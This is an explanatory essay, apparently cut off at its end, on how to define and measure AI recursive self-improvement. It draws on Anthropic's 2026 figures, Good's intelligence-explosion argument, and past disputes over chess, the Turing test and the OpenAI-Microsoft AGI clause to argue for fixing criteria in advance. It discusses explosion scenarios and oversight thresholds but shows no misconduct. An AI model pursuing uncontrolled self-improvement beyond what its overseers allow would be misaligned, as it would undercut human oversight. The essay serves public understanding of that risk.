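# Deciding in advance what would count as AI systems improving themselves

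## What AI self-improvement is and why its definition is disputed

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that makes AI systems more capable. People have argued since the 1960s about whether it will happen and how fast it would go. By late 2026 the argument had become a practical problem, because two people could accept every figure a company published and still disagree about whether its AI was improving itself.

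In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of that work, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. One reader concludes from the 26% that the AI is improving itself, while another concludes from the human supervision that Anthropic's staff are improving the AI with a very good tool. More figures from Anthropic would not settle their disagreement, because neither said beforehand which figure would change their mind.

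### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and developers build these models in a cycle. Researchers start with an idea, such as a new mixture of training data or a different way of rewarding good answers. Engineers turn the idea into code, and the team tests it on a small model, which costs little to train. Ideas that work there go into a full training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the numbers inside the model over weeks or months. Staff then evaluate the finished model to find out what it can do and where it misbehaves, and what they learn gives them ideas for the next one.

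AI now takes part in every stage of this cycle, though very unevenly. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic's in-house institute in June 2026, reviews the evidence. The change is clearest in coding. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Claude is also strong at experiments once somebody else has set the goal. With each new model Anthropic repeats one test: it gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the same result in less time. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much slack the starting code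 contains, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52-fold.)

In a harder trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

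People still matter most in choosing what to work on. To track how Claude compares with them, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the staff went wrong, so these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

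In training runs and evaluation, Claude works more as a troubleshooter and reviewer. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the one setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change to the company's code.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research vary. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI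 systems, put the company's overall pace at only about double its earlier rate.

Part of the gap can be explained by Amdahl's law, the principle in computer science that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose that AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the old time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the job would go only 5 times faster. Anthropic has already met this limit, as human review of code has become a bottleneck there. AI can therefore do a large share of the work while speeding up the whole only modestly, so a person who asks whether AI is improving itself has to say whether they mean the share of work automated or the gain in speed.

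### Good's argument of 1965

The idea is much older than the systems. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument is short:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
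3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. People often leave out this condition, but *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the full sentence.

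The first three steps are hard to fault. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. The fourth step, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, is the weak one, because improvements can continue forever without exploding. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the one before it did, the gains (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never total more than twice the first. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or grow from one round to the next, even as the easy improvements run out. It also requires chips, electricity and time for experiments, and a better designer does not automatically get more of those. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the growth of power grids among the things that could stall the present trend.

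Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. For someone judging a company in 2026, the missed date matters less than Good's starting point, which was a machine that already beats everyone at everything. Claude beats skilled people at speeding up training code, but when they choose their next step well, its choice is usually worse. Good's argument does not help decide when such a mix of abilities counts as the start of the process.

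### The terms

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is the current name for Good's loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps to produce the next. For example, a model writes faster training code, the code helps to train a better model, and the better model writes even faster code. *Full RSI* is the version that needs no human work. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* quotes one of Anthropic's co-founders, who imagined telling a model to make a better version of itself and having it do that alone.

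A *criterion* is a written statement of what people must observe for a milestone to count as reached, such as "a model has trained a successor that outscores it on these ten tests, without any person writing code or choosing experiments". A criterion becomes a *threshold* when a company or government attaches a duty to it, such as a company's promise to halt training the day the criterion is met.

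A *baseline* is an earlier period or rate used for comparison with present progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The earlier two years are the baseline. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, such as lines of code for an engineer's productivity.

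### Who gains from a loose term

Each side has some reason to leave RSI vague. Without a written criterion, a sceptic can dismiss any result as "not really self-improvement", because there is always some step that people still do. A few years ago that step could be writing code, and now it is choosing problems. Critics whom Scribner cites say that the supposed milestone is mostly automated coding. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that attempts to get models to train new models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). He may well be right, but until someone says how big a leap has to be, sceptics can give the same reply to every new result.

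People who worry about AI self-improvement can just as safely say that it has already begun. Thickstun also gives them an argument, pointing out that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI), then RSI started some time ago and nothing that happens now could show otherwise. But a term that already applied to the clumsy coding assistants of 2023 is not much use as a warning. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, focuses instead on the approach to full autonomy. He reads Anthropic's charts as showing a steady move towards it and calls the whole project probably the worst idea in human history.

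A company has the most room to exploit the disputed definition, because it can claim RSI when talking to investors and deny it when the claim would create a duty. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, published its June warning about RSI while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) made a similar point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting both the chief executive's call for a slowdown and the company's talk of a $30 trillion market. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in the June warning along with a lot of sincere belief.

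None of this shows that Anthropic chose its words for money. Karpf allowed that the concern might be genuine, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to publish so many caveats about its own numbers. But outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic's motives were. If a company defines RSI in advance, readers can check its later claims against that definition instead of arguing mostly about its motives. Motives came up again in the autumn, when critics and the company disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

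### "Not there yet" and "starting to happen"

Anthropic's public statements in 2026 show that whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun can depend on how it is defined. In June, Favaro and Clark defined RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote, "We are not there yet." On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this dynamic recursive self-improvement and said that "it is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic.

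Anthropic's RSI status did not change between June and September under either definition, although the two headlines alone suggest that it reached RSI over the summer. The June definition describes an end point at which people are no longer involved in the work. Anthropic had not reached that point in June or in September, when its own figures showed no measured work running with full autonomy. Amodei's definition describes a process, which can start long before it finishes. Anthropic arguably met that definition in both months, because the June post had already said that AI was speeding up the development of AI. Amodei's essay links to that post as a description of the process under way.

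The technology also changed. Claude's "leads" share rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". A reader who compares "not there yet" with "starting to happen" therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the technology and how much from the change of definition.

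The looser sense was in use before September. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. The same article reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, so it used one name for both the process and its end point. By November, Amodei was using the word "full" to distinguish the two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which makes sense only if the full version had not yet happened.

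Anthropic's June post described AI systems that build their successors "fully autonomously", which Scientific American paraphrased as "with little human input". Anthropic's wording is more precise because it allows no human input, while the magazine's leaves open how much counts as little. Paraphrases can easily lose this precision, and the difference could affect which systems qualify. A company whose staff only choose the problems and approve the results might fail Anthropic's test but pass the magazine's.

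## The argument for fixing the criterion first, tested on earlier AI disputes

Anyone who waits for the results before choosing between a strict and a loose definition of RSI can choose the verdict as well. The argument for writing the criterion first is that nobody should have that choice. It has four premises:

1. People who choose a criterion after the event tend to choose one that suits what they already believed.
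2. People find it harder to bend a criterion that they wrote down before the event.
3. People already understand AI self-improvement well enough to write one.
4. Holding people to a criterion brings more benefit than cost.

If all four premises are true, everyone in the dispute should write down now what would change their mind. The first premise is a claim about how people behave, so we can test it against the history of AI. Since the 1950s, people have repeatedly named something that only an intelligent machine could do, and then watched a machine do it.

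### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone. Programs that could beat anyone might come along, he wrote, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue was an IBM computer program that only played chess. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. An improved version beat him in a six-game match in May 1997. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, describes how little the machine understood. All it could do was produce extremely good moves. It could not learn, say what checkmate is, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever stand on a white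 one.

Hofstadter gave his new view just after the first match, in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, adding that he now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. He called Deep Blue's win a watershed, but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

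Hofstadter had changed his belief about chess but not about machines. This is the usual example of the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Hofstadter had described the habit himself in the same 1979 book, where he credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites him as an authority on the effect.

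Another sceptic, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, had told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong. He also rejected the most popular excuse of the day, that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the brain's steps would look just as blind if people could see them. He still thought Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow that it couldn't recognise a chess piece or chat about the game it had just won.

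The philosopher John Searle had argued for years that machines could not think, and his response to Deep Blue was consistent with that view. He told the New York Times that Deep Blue was no more important than a pocket calculator, because human intelligence requires consciousness. But he didn't name anything a machine could do that would count as evidence of consciousness, so no result could have shown him to be wrong.

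People who believed in thinking machines also misjudged chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon had expected a program that played as grandmasters do, recognising promising moves and ignoring the rest, and he had helped to design one. In 1996 he conceded that he had not foreseen how much chess programs would rely on brute-force calculation, but he still counted Deep Blue as a success. The Spokesman-Review reported that its mixture of calculation and selection was "not unlike" the human one, only in different proportions, and that Simon said he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking".

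Hofstadter concluded from the machine's results that chess needs no thought, while Simon concluded from the same results that the machine was thinking. Each man kept his view of machines, Hofstadter by making the test count for less and Simon by loosening his idea of what counted as a pass. This is good evidence for the first premise, and it shows that people bend the criterion in both directions.

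### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. For decades people treated the game as the main test of machine intelligence, though Turing never set a pass mark. He only forecast that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

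In 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. The university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the study, which had nearly 500 participants, some of them students and the rest recruited online. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI for five minutes (15 in a repeat of the study), and then picked the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

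The two strong models got these scores only when the researchers gave them a "persona", a set of instructions to play a particular kind of person. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. GPT-4.5's lower score still passed Turing's 30% threshold, but not the stricter standard of doing as well as a real person. After 75 years of discussion, nobody had settled which standard counts, or whether the machine may be given a persona.

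Opinion after the event split roughly as the first premise predicts. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts people into those who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they haven't passed. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) belongs to the first group and treats the result as a "yes" to the question behind Turing's game. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, said instead that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", which is increasingly how humanlike a machine seems.

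Bergen changed the meaning of the test after a machine had passed it, which looks like the AI effect again, but his reason came from the experiment. The models won by making humanlike mistakes, and knowledge had little to do with it. Many researchers had also given up on the test before any machine passed. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University institute, the field largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. Searle had argued since 1980 that a program could pass without understanding a word. Nobody can accuse these earlier critics of changing the rules because a machine passed. The charge fits better those who respected the test until 2025 and then found it uninteresting, but they are hard to identify because hardly any of them put their earlier respect in writing.

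### AGI in the OpenAI and Microsoft contracts

Disputes over chess and the Turing test mostly put reputations at risk, but money depended on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed to know when that happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording after that agreement.

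The charter's definition was no use for this. It doesn't say how much work is "most", who measures it, or whether the system has to do the work or only be able to. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement of 2023 had added a number. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The number is far easier to check than the charter, but it measures something else. A very popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most jobs, and a machine that outperformed everyone at everything might earn nothing in its first month. (Even the number left room for argument, because being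 able to generate a profit is different from having made one.)

The companies also changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare it (Computing, *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*). In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration it made, so it could no longer settle the question alone. The announcement didn't explain how the experts would recognise AGI, a question Scientific American raised three weeks later. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition had not changed.

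A new agreement, announced two months later on 27 April 2026, gave Microsoft a licence through 2032 and made OpenAI's payments to it "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, both took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Nobody had declared AGI, so this case cannot show how people choose a criterion once the event has happened, but it is relevant to the second premise. The AGI clause was in a written contract between two companies with good lawyers, yet they changed its criterion from a description of work to a sum of money, then added a panel, and then removed the clause. Putting it in writing did not prevent this, because the two companies were the only parties bound by it and could change it whenever they agreed.

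### What experts do when their forecasts fail

People remember these stories because they are good stories, so they make a poor sample. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, collected evidence more systematically. He asked specialists in world politics for forecasts and later went back to those who had been wrong. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how they defended themselves.

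Most of the experts hardly changed their views. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They pointed to the hardliners' coup of 1991 and said it had almost succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or get harsher. They tended to say that it would have, if F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had not happened to be in charge of the two sides. Some experts said they had been right about what would happen and wrong only about when. Some claimed to have made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry.

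Any one of these excuses may be true. The coup might have succeeded, and Tetlock warned against treating every defence as bias. But the pattern across experts looks like bias. The more confident they had been, the more likely they were to defend the failed forecast. Those who used strong defences stayed as confident as before, while the others became less confident. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that, according to Tetlock's later book, experts often pleaded that their own forecasts had been near misses, but almost nobody excused a rival's failed forecast for the same reason.

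Tetlock also adjusted his scoring to allow for some of the excuses. The "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain everything through one big idea, had forecast worst, and they still did worse than the others after the adjustment.

Kunda (1990), a review of motivated reasoning research, concludes that people who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the ones most likely to produce it. Someone in the second group can reason honestly and carefully at every step without noticing that they chose those steps because they led to the answer they wanted. The first premise therefore looks right as a description of a tendency, and the tendency is strongest in those who began most certain. That should worry anyone waiting for AI researchers and their critics to judge self-improvement when the time comes, because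 many on both sides are very certain.

### Telling learning from moving the goalposts

Hofstadter was right in 1996 that chess doesn't require general intelligence, and this is a problem for complaints about the AI effect. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million move sequences a second, and it could do nothing else. If he had insisted, for the sake of consistency, that a machine that beats the champion must be intelligent, he would have been wrong. Any rule that forbids people to change a criterion would also prevent them from correcting it based on what they learn from the event.

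One way to tell the two apart is timing, since a person who announces a change before the result does not yet know whom it will help. Another is whether the person is giving up something they want to keep, which people seldom do except in response to evidence. Tetlock's near misses suggest also checking whether the person would accept the same move from an opponent. It also helps if whoever drops a criterion names another that could go against them later, because otherwise they can keep dropping criteria indefinitely.

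Committing to a position before the result is known is not a strong enough test. Davis wrote that the event had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's chess prediction, but argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it, and Davis took this power to abstract to be the real subject of Hofstadter's book. He added that the point would stand even if a later program took away that advantage. So he announced before the 1997 match that a defeat for Kasparov would not change his mind. But if Kasparov's win counted as evidence for the theory, his defeat a year later should have counted against it.

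McDermott was much more willing to say things that hurt his own case. He told his readers about a failed forecast that only his students had heard, and he rejected an argument that would have helped his side. He also named abilities Deep Blue lacked that somebody could check, such as holding a conversation about the game.

In Hofstadter's case the answer took 27 years. His 1996 remarks look suspicious on their own, because he made them after Deep Blue had shown its strength, and he gave up a view about chess but kept his much larger view about machines. In the same interview, though, he replaced chess with music and literature, which he said need a soul, and he said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level. By 2023, programs could answer hard questions in plain language and write poetry. In an interview that year, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes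 his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing, that AI might soon be far more intelligent than people, and that the idea terrified and depressed him every day. He could have said instead that poetry, too, had turned out not to require thought.

The 2023 interview also shows the value of a written record. Hofstadter now listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had toppled his beliefs, but in 1996 he had said that Deep Blue's success had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. Without the newspaper report of that remark, nobody would know that his account had changed. Perhaps Deep Blue shook him more than he let on, or perhaps the later shocks changed how he remembered it.

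Bergen offered his reading of the Turing test after the result, but it made his team's main finding less impressive as a sign of intelligence, so it probably counts as learning. Simon admitted he was wrong about the date and the method but conceded nothing on the main question. The AGI clause is the hardest to judge. It is reassuring that the companies made each change before anyone claimed AGI, and that both had to sign it. But the most important terms were secret until journalists obtained them, and the public had no say in the terms or the changes.

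### Objections

#### People know more after the event

The chess story suggests that a criterion chosen after the event may be better than one fixed in advance, because it can draw on what the event taught. But people don't have to choose between the two. They can first say whether the old criterion was met, and then argue that it was a bad one. Davis's review does this in the right order, with "thoroughly disproved" first and the deeper sense second. Disputes go wrong when people drop the old criterion without saying so and never say whether it was met.

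#### Written criteria bend too

Tetlock could show his experts the forecasts they had given him, but they still defended themselves. Writing something down evidently does not stop the writer from explaining it away, but it lets other people see the writer doing so. It also protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember what one expected. Collins reports Tetlock's remark that it is hard to tell people they got it wrong if they think they got it right.

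The second premise therefore holds better for audiences than for authors. It requires a criterion that is public and, preferably, that its author cannot change alone. The AGI clause was not public, and its authors could change it. Some bets and forecasting questions have met both conditions, and their wording has stayed the same even when the loser disliked the outcome.

#### Self-improvement has no starting moment

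AI self-improvement will have no obvious starting point, because AI takes over research a little at a time, and even a single task may mix human and machine work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) does not separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, because real workflows combine the two in complicated ways. Claude came to lead 26% of Anthropic's research, and no point in that rise stands out as the start of self-improvement.

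But people often draw useful lines across continuous quantities. The legal alcohol limit for drivers works because legislators fixed it before the police stopped anyone, even though drivers do not suddenly become dangerous at that level. Similarly, a sceptic could say today that they will take self-improvement seriously once AI leads half of the measured research at a frontier company. Half is an arbitrary threshold, but it is useful because the sceptic chose it before knowing whether the figure would be 45% or 55%. After the 1996 chess match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo joked that people would need a "new arbitrary measure" and suggested the board game Go. Go was a good suggestion, even if arbitrary, because everybody could tell when a machine had succeeded at it.

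The objection is partly right. Whoever loses by a narrow margin will correctly complain that the threshold was arbitrary. A single threshold also tempts a company to stop at 49% or reclassify a few tasks. Setting several thresholds at different levels helps, because narrowly missing one no longer decides the whole question.

#### Rival theories predict the same early evidence

A more serious doubt comes from Toner and colleagues, who conclude that it will be difficult to use evidence to decide "in advance" between two views of AI progress. Their report is based on closed discussions that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held over a day and a half in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI to automate AI research quickly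 and become far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important respects.

Each group can explain unfavourable evidence without changing its forecast. In 2025, AI models were still clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer, which somebody would soon improve. Evidence of fast progress is also open to both readings. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will help automate the rest. Sceptics reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress only means getting stuck on the harder tasks sooner.

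Four pictures of how automation might go underlie the two groups. Toner and colleagues described them to keep people from talking past each other.

| Picture | While AI takes on more of the research | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Productivity rises a little at first (say 20%), then 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold | AI overcomes each bottleneck, and people drop out of the work |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more of the work | The results are too small to drive further gains, and abilities level off fairly early |
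| Amdahl's law | Coding and experiments speed up | Tasks that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, hold the pace down |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast | People keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do |

The middle column is the difficult one, because a company in which AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments could be in the early part of any row. Anthropic's 26% figure is consistent with all four rows.

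Jang notes in *Underdetermination at the frontier* that philosophers of science have long called this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. It usually arises because a theory needs background assumptions to make predictions, so a person whose prediction fails can always blame an assumption. Jang's example is the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, he kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Le Verrier defended Newton's laws the same way both times, and nobody could know at the time that he was right only about Neptune.

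This seems correct, and it limits what an early criterion can do. No figure available in 2026 will prove that an explosion is coming or that it isn't. But the finding is about forecasts of where automation leads, while most criteria are used only to check whether a stated thing has happened yet. Two people who disagree completely about the last column of the table can still agree in advance on what would count as a model training its successor without help, and can later agree on whether one has.

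Le Verrier's work also suggests how to get more out of early evidence. He calculated the position of the unseen body pulling on Uranus, and astronomers pointed a telescope there. His claim that Vulcan existed could also be checked, and people looked for it for decades without success. Both sides in the AI dispute can make their excuses checkable in the same way. Someone who blamed the software in 2025 could have said how well models would use a computer once the software improved, and by what date. Someone who thinks that companies have automated only the easy tasks could name a hard one and say how long it will stay unautomated. Each excuse then becomes a small forecast, and everyone can see if one person makes five and gets them all wrong.

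Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting many indicators, a few of which would help distinguish between the scenarios in the table. The expanding pie looks more likely if researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do. The explosion looks more likely if AI moves quickly from coding to running experiments and then to having ideas, with each step taking less time than the one before.

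No wording of the criterion can fix the problem of timing. Data on the hardest tasks, such as setting the direction of research, may not appear until shortly before AI automates everything. Jang worries that the decisive evidence may come too late for governments to prepare. A criterion that requires certainty would be met too late to serve as a warning, so one that gives early warning must carry some risk of a false alarm.

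#### Definitions written in ignorance pick the wrong thing

Suppose a government in 1979 had adopted Hofstadter's view that any computer able to beat the world chess champion must have general intelligence, and had resolved to declare an emergency when one did. It would have declared the emergency in May 1997 over a machine that could not explain checkmate. The $100 billion figure in the AGI contract might have been just as poor a criterion. Criteria for self-improvement may be no better, since nobody has ever seen an AI system improve itself.

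Criteria for AI self-improvement may do better than the chess criterion did because they can be closer to what people care about. The chess criterion worked well as a test of chess, since nobody disputed who had won. The mistake was to infer general intelligence from winning. A criterion for self-improvement can avoid most of that inference by describing AI research directly. If a model designs and trains a better successor with no human help, that is AI self-improvement, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to say so.

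Many of the easier criteria are proxies, much as chess was a proxy for thinking. The share of a company's code that AI writes, for example, is only a proxy for how much AI speeds up the research. Anyone who adopts such a criterion should therefore also write down what they will conclude if it is met in an unimpressive way. Simon could have said in 1957 whether a champion that won mainly by brute force would count as thinking, rather than having to decide in 1996, when he already knew which answer he wanted.

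A wrong criterion can still be useful. Hofstadter's prediction was definite enough to fail, and people learned something about chess and about intelligence when it did. Deep Blue's win in 1997 would not have disproved a vaguer prediction, such as that the best chess programs would be "in some sense" intelligent, so people would have learned nothing from it.

#### The cost may exceed the benefit

The risk of committing to a criterion depends mostly on what happens when it is met. A researcher who writes "I will change my mind if this happens by 2028" risks only looking foolish, though Tetlock's experts went to some trouble to avoid even that. A company that promises to stop training a model could lose months to its rivals over a false alarm. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. A company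 under that pressure has a strong incentive to reinterpret the criterion so that it doesn't have to stop.

But without agreement in advance on what new figures would mean, the companies, who see the evidence first, will also be the first to interpret it. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside a few companies, with hardly any visible effect until the resulting systems are deployed. Outsiders currently depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" of information.

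The least burdensome answer is to attach small duties to early criteria and large ones only to criteria that are hard to meet by accident. A company that meets an early criterion might have to publish its figures or call in an outside reviewer. If the criterion turns out to be wrong, the company has wasted a few weeks of staff time and can replace the criterion under rules it published beforehand. A promise to halt all training needs a much better criterion, because a company caught by a bad one will be tempted to remove it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI criterion.

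## What "self", "improvement" and "recursive" have to mean

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the company's new coding model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.3-Codex*, staff used early versions to find bugs in the training run, handle deployment and interpret test results. Some headlines said that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, because some other software firms now use AI for similar jobs.

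Ars Technica accepted OpenAI's list of jobs and objected only to the description. To settle a disagreement like this, people have to decide what must improve, how much humans may still do, what counts as better, whether one gain has to help produce the next, and how large the gains have to be.

### What improves

A chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has improved an answer, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. An agent (a model that works through a task in steps using tools) can also edit the software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, which includes the agent's instructions, tools and memory. These changes last, but the model stays the same. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An AI system can also improve the evaluator (the test or judge that decides which version is better), the research process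 that leads to new models, or a successor model.

Researchers use "self-improvement" for all of these. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted most of them into four categories by what the system improves:

- Deployment-time self-evolution (393 papers): the system gets better while in use, by revising its outputs, adjusting its weights for the task at hand, or changing its own harness.
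- Training-time self-iteration (340 papers): the system generates data, rewards or teaching signals that update its own weights.
- Self-evaluation (318 papers): the evaluator itself gets better.
- Auto research (139 papers): the system does AI research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and discovering algorithms.

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Successor models have no category of their own and fall under auto research, which also covers much more modest work. A system that designs the next Claude would be classed with one that finds a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, although most people worry only about the first.

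A system that changes itself has not necessarily improved. Chen and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a test of the written procedures that agents load before a task. Procedures written by people raised the agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by AI models produced no measurable gain.

### How much people still do

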